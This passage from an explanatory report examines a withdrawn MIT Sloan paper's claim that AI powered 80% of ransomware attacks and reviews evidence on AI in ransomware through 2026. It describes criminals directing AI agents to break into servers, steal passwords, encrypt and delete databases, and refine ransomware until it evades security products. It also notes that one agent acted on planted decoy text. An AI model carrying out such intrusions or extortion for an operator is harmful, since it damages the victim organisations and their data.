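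His point about preparation is accurate. The executive summary urges companies to act, and the last chapter consists of advice.

The point about measurement is hard to reconcile with the paper. If someone still needs to find a way to measure AI use, nobody knows that AI drives 80% of attacks. Yet the title and summary both state that share as fact. The summary also calls the research "data-driven" and contains no appeal for better measurement. CAMS had touched on the problem in public at the May conference. A few hours after Madnick gave the audience the 80% figure, speakers in a session on insurance asked them how a company could measure how much of its risk was truly due to AI.

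The paper's own numbers don't show that criminals are using AI more, though Siegel may well be right that they are. In 2023 the eight "AI-enabled" groups had 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 events, or 82.2%. By the paper's method, AI's share of ransomware fell slightly in 2024, to 80.8%. But the method can't detect AI use, so the fall isn't evidence that criminals were using it less.

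## The figure after withdrawal and the evidence on AI in ransomware through 2026

### The promised revision

CAMS had not publicly listed a revised paper by December 2026, more than a year after Siegel said one was on its way. The group lists its recent publications in the *CAMS Research Framework*, which includes many other papers Siegel co-wrote. A revision may be circulating privately, since CAMS keeps its current white papers on a members-only page. In May 2026, Church's article still carried the editor's note saying the paper was "being updated".

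Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025) covers the quarter in which the paper was withdrawn but does not mention the withdrawal. Neither the group's *Newsletter #63* (2026) nor the programme for its June 2026 conference, *Cybersecurity and the Next Wave of AI Systems* (2026), mentions a revision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion piece from late 2025, described the paper's removal as temporary. That was a fair reading of MIT's notice at the time, but a year later it looks wrong.

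Siegel and his co-author Sander Zeijlemaker now help lead CyGENT, a project with a €0.7 million grant. According to the conference programme from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the project will use shared malware collections to distinguish AI-driven malware from other malware. Classifying individual files would avoid the paper's error of counting whole groups, but it wouldn't show whether a criminal used a chatbot to write the phishing email or negotiate the ransom.

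### Copies of the 80% claim

The 80% figure remained online after the paper's withdrawal. CAMS had repeated it in *Newsletter #59* (Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, 2025), writing that the researchers had been able to "determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. In August 2026, the group still listed that issue on its newsletter page, *Subscribe to the CAMS Newsletter*.

In March 2026, TechRadar's first article had no correction and no link to the site's later story about the withdrawal. Pixel Envy pointed out that the same journalist, Efosa Udinmwen, wrote both. In the second, he reported that several outlets had cited the paper but didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them.

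Sivesind's story was also uncorrected in July 2026. Mugglehead, a Canadian investment magazine, had not corrected *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* either, which credited the research to MIT alone. Cybersecurity News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*, which presents the figure as "recent research", was still online in late August.

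### AI-written malware

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, concluded in its December 2025 assessment *LLMs & Ransomware* that language models were speeding up ransomware operations without fundamentally changing them. For example, a Russian-speaking criminal might not realise that a stolen file called "Rechnung" is a German invoice, but a model can pick out financial documents in many languages. The team warned that it is easy to mistake a few cases for a revolution. In its view, outsiders learn how criminals use AI mainly from the companies that run the models and, more rarely, from victims who find traces of a model in their systems.

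In August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. As the program ran, a language model wrote the scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. Security analysts mistook it for criminal malware, but it came from a university laboratory, as NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains. A team including the doctoral candidate Md Raz had built it as a proof of concept called "Ransomware 3.0", and it doesn't work outside the laboratory. Raz thought that real attackers were probably developing something similar.

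Infosecurity Magazine still used PromptLock as one of its two examples of AI-powered ransomware, without mentioning that it came from New York University. The other was FunkSec, the group with the strongest evidence of AI use among the eight that the withdrawn paper counted as using AI.

Criminals have used models to develop ransomware too. *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an August 2026 report by the threat intelligence company ZeroFox, summarises a case that Sophos disclosed in June. Several AI agents wrote and repeatedly tested ransomware until it could get past major security products. People then deployed it and handled the negotiations. ZeroFox doesn't explain how Sophos established who did what.

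AI-written code can also make ransomware less effective for extortion. ZeroFox mentions a 2026 case in which a model reportedly introduced an encryption bug into the Sicarii ransomware, so victims couldn't recover their files even with a working decryption program.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations. According to SentinelLABS, the criminal had Claude do much of the technical work of the break-ins, decide which data to steal, work out how much to demand and tailor the ransom notes. ZeroFox adds that a person directed the campaign throughout and that demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

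Anthropic could know this because the criminal was using its service. The campaign extorted victims over stolen data, so it counts as ransomware only in the broad sense. SentinelLABS thought a well-resourced ransomware group could have carried out every step without AI, but would have needed far more people.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported the best-documented case in July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), which takes its title from Sysdig's name for the attacker, describes what the company believes to be the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. An AI agent got in through a server with a known flaw, collected passwords and then attacked a separate production database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

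According to ZeroFox, Sysdig later confirmed to journalists that a person had chosen the victim and set up the operation and its servers. Sysdig couldn't determine where the agent got the database administrator's password, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark's term for the model's role, "end-to-end", therefore applies to the intrusion but not to the planning.

Sysdig had unusually good evidence because it captured the code the agent sent, in more than 600 separate pieces. Clark gives three main reasons for thinking that a model wrote it:

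- The code contained running commentary on why the attacker was choosing each target. People rarely annotate commands that they will use once.
- After a failed login, the attacker found the cause and sent a working 15-line correction within 31 seconds.
- The attacker acted on plain-language text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

Clark calls that text "planted", which suggests that the first server was at least partly a decoy. There is strong evidence that a model wrote and adapted the commands, but weaker evidence of how much guidance it had, because Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions.

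The extortion was badly botched. The agent created an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so paying would not have brought the data back. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it is also a working wallet. Sysdig couldn't tell whether the model had made up the payment details or the operator had provided them.

Others were less impressed than Sysdig. In Expel's *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026), the analyst Aaron Walton stressed that a person still directed the model and that this person seemed unskilled. The security company NCC Group thought the attack might have been a proof of concept, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help*.

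At least one news report also overstated the AI's role. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Sysdig found that the AI had negotiated with the victim. Clark describes a ransom note but no negotiation.

Seventeen days later, the agent returned to the first server with EncForge, a program built to encrypt AI models and their training data. When its first attempt failed, it changed its approach and got the program running. ZeroFox reports that EncForge did not have the lost-key problem and takes this as a sign that the operator had learned from the first attack.

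Established groups have also used AI to break in. In *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, Uren (2026) described the June 2026 FortiBleed campaign as an AI-driven hacking operation with links to the ransomware groups INC and Lynx, which used the stolen passwords for extortion. According to Uren, these groups use AI to attack more victims because fewer are paying.

### AI in ransom negotiations

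Some groups use AI mainly after they have stolen data. FulcrumSec, which appeared around September 2025, gets in by simple means such as exposed passwords and unpatched software. It then uses AI to analyse the stolen data so it can tell victims exactly what it has and why it is demanding a particular sum. Uren bases this account on research by the security company GuidePoint and on the group's statements to journalists and researchers.

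FulcrumSec said it had stolen 700,717 files from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and that a team of AI agents had analysed the company's private drug-discovery models. It first demanded $25 million. After breaking into the technology company Avnet, it claimed to have used Avnet's own access key to pay for ChatGPT's summary of the stolen data. These claims warrant caution because the group has a strong incentive to exaggerate how well it understands its victims' secrets. But it also gives researchers and journalists detailed, neatly formatted reports on its victims, so they can see some of the results themselves.

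GuidePoint believes, based on how DragonForce negotiates, that the group also uses language models to put psychological pressure on victims. The group has claimed to have lawyers on staff, implying that it understands the victim's legal exposure. According to SentinelLABS, another group, Global Group, began advertising an "AI-Assisted Chat" in mid-2025, which it said would tailor messages to a victim's revenue and past behaviour. The advertisement was aimed at other criminals and doesn't show how well the feature works or how often anyone uses it.

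Uren contrasts FulcrumSec and DragonForce, which have sometimes received payment, with lone hackers who used AI to break in but struggled to make money from the access. One breached nine Mexican government agencies, and another breached at least 14 companies.

### Attempts at measurement

Individual cases show what is possible but not how common it is. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, Unit 42, contains the largest published count of AI-linked malware. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found that 12 of them, or 3%, had appeared on its customers' computers. Seven of those 12 were versions of FunkSec's ransomware. Most of the other 393 were research prototypes, files that companies had uploaded to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

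Unit 42 examined individual files, so it didn't repeat the group-level error. Its 3% is the share of AI-linked samples that reached customers, so it isn't comparable to the 80%, which was meant to be the share of attacks that used AI. A single sample can also appear in many attacks, and one fake recipe app reached more than 50 organisations. The method misses any use of AI that leaves no trace in a malware file, such as in phishing emails or negotiations.

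Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its customer data end in June 2025, before Anthropic's disclosure and long before JADEPUFFER. This helps explain why the team's leaders sounded far more alarmed at a press briefing covered in CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. They described a current case in which an attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications at one company in under 10 hours, which they estimated would once have taken at least 10 days. They didn't call it a ransomware attack. Sherrod DeGrippo, one of the team's vice presidents, said that attackers used AI at every stage, but for now "piece by piece by piece".

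Palo Alto Networks' February 2026 review of its incident-response cases covered more than 750 incidents in 50 countries (Milburn, 2026). The company's *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that weaknesses in logins and access rights played a material role in almost 90% of investigations. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* reports that 65% of break-ins began with such a weakness.

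These figures cover intrusions of all kinds and don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Milburn also reported that the time attackers took to steal data had fallen from five hours to about 72 minutes, and that AI may have contributed. Better scripts or more practice could also explain the faster theft.

Madnick, who presented the 80% figure in May 2025, has since analysed more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents with his colleague Angelica Marotta, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan. The security company Halcyon tracked mentions of AI on criminal forums and messaging channels and found that they rose from 38 posts in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, according to ZeroFox. This count measures interest in AI, and ZeroFox had not yet seen anyone selling a ready-made kit for autonomous attacks.

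| Source | What it counts | Period | Result | How it identifies AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siegel and colleagues | Attacks by eight "AI-enabled" groups, out of all those the paper recorded | 2024 (the paper also says 2023–2024) | 2,272 of 2,811 (80.83%) | By group |
| Unit 42 | AI-linked malware samples that reached customers | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405 | By file |
| Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, on Marotta and Madnick | Documented AI-related cyber incidents | 2023 to 2025 | More than 70 | By incident |
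| ZeroFox, on Halcyon | Criminals' posts mentioning AI | December 2025 to February 2026 | 38, rising to 1,486 | By topic of post |
| Milburn, on Palo Alto Networks | Intrusions of all kinds | Published February 2026 | More than 750 | Not counted |

Of these sources, only the withdrawn paper claims to give the share of ransomware attacks that use AI. Marotta and Madnick come closest to attack-level evidence, but they collected only incidents involving AI, so their count can't show what proportion of all attacks those incidents make up.

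### Beaumont's dismissal and the 2024 figure

In the JADEPUFFER case, a language model carried out most of a ransomware attack, and established extortion groups now use models to find or pressure victims. Kevin Beaumont's late 2025 statement that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" therefore doesn't hold for 2026. It was arguably too sweeping even when he made it, since Anthropic had already disclosed its extortion case.

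His underlying argument, that attackers get in through stolen credentials and unpatched devices, has held up better. Palo Alto Networks' figures still point to logins as a way in, and in the JADEPUFFER attack, AI got in through a flaw that the software's developer had fixed more than a year earlier.

The later cases don't support the 80% figure either, because an attack in July 2026 can't show what criminals did in 2024, when the available models were much weaker. For example, Siegel and colleagues counted DragonForce among the eight groups using AI, and GuidePoint's findings suggest that they may have been right about the group, at least by 2026. But those findings concern pressure during negotiations and don't show that AI played any part in the 84 earlier attacks that the paper attributed to DragonForce.

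The known cases are also few. Anthropic's report covers at least 17 victims, JADEPUFFER's first attack had one, and FulcrumSec claims 25. Even if AI played a part in every FulcrumSec attack, that makes 43 victims, while the paper attributed 2,272 attacks to AI-using groups. The true number is certainly higher, because most uses of AI leave no trace investigators could find. ZeroFox says that the most capable groups have good reason to keep their AI tools secret, so the clumsy attacks that become public probably understate what criminals can do.
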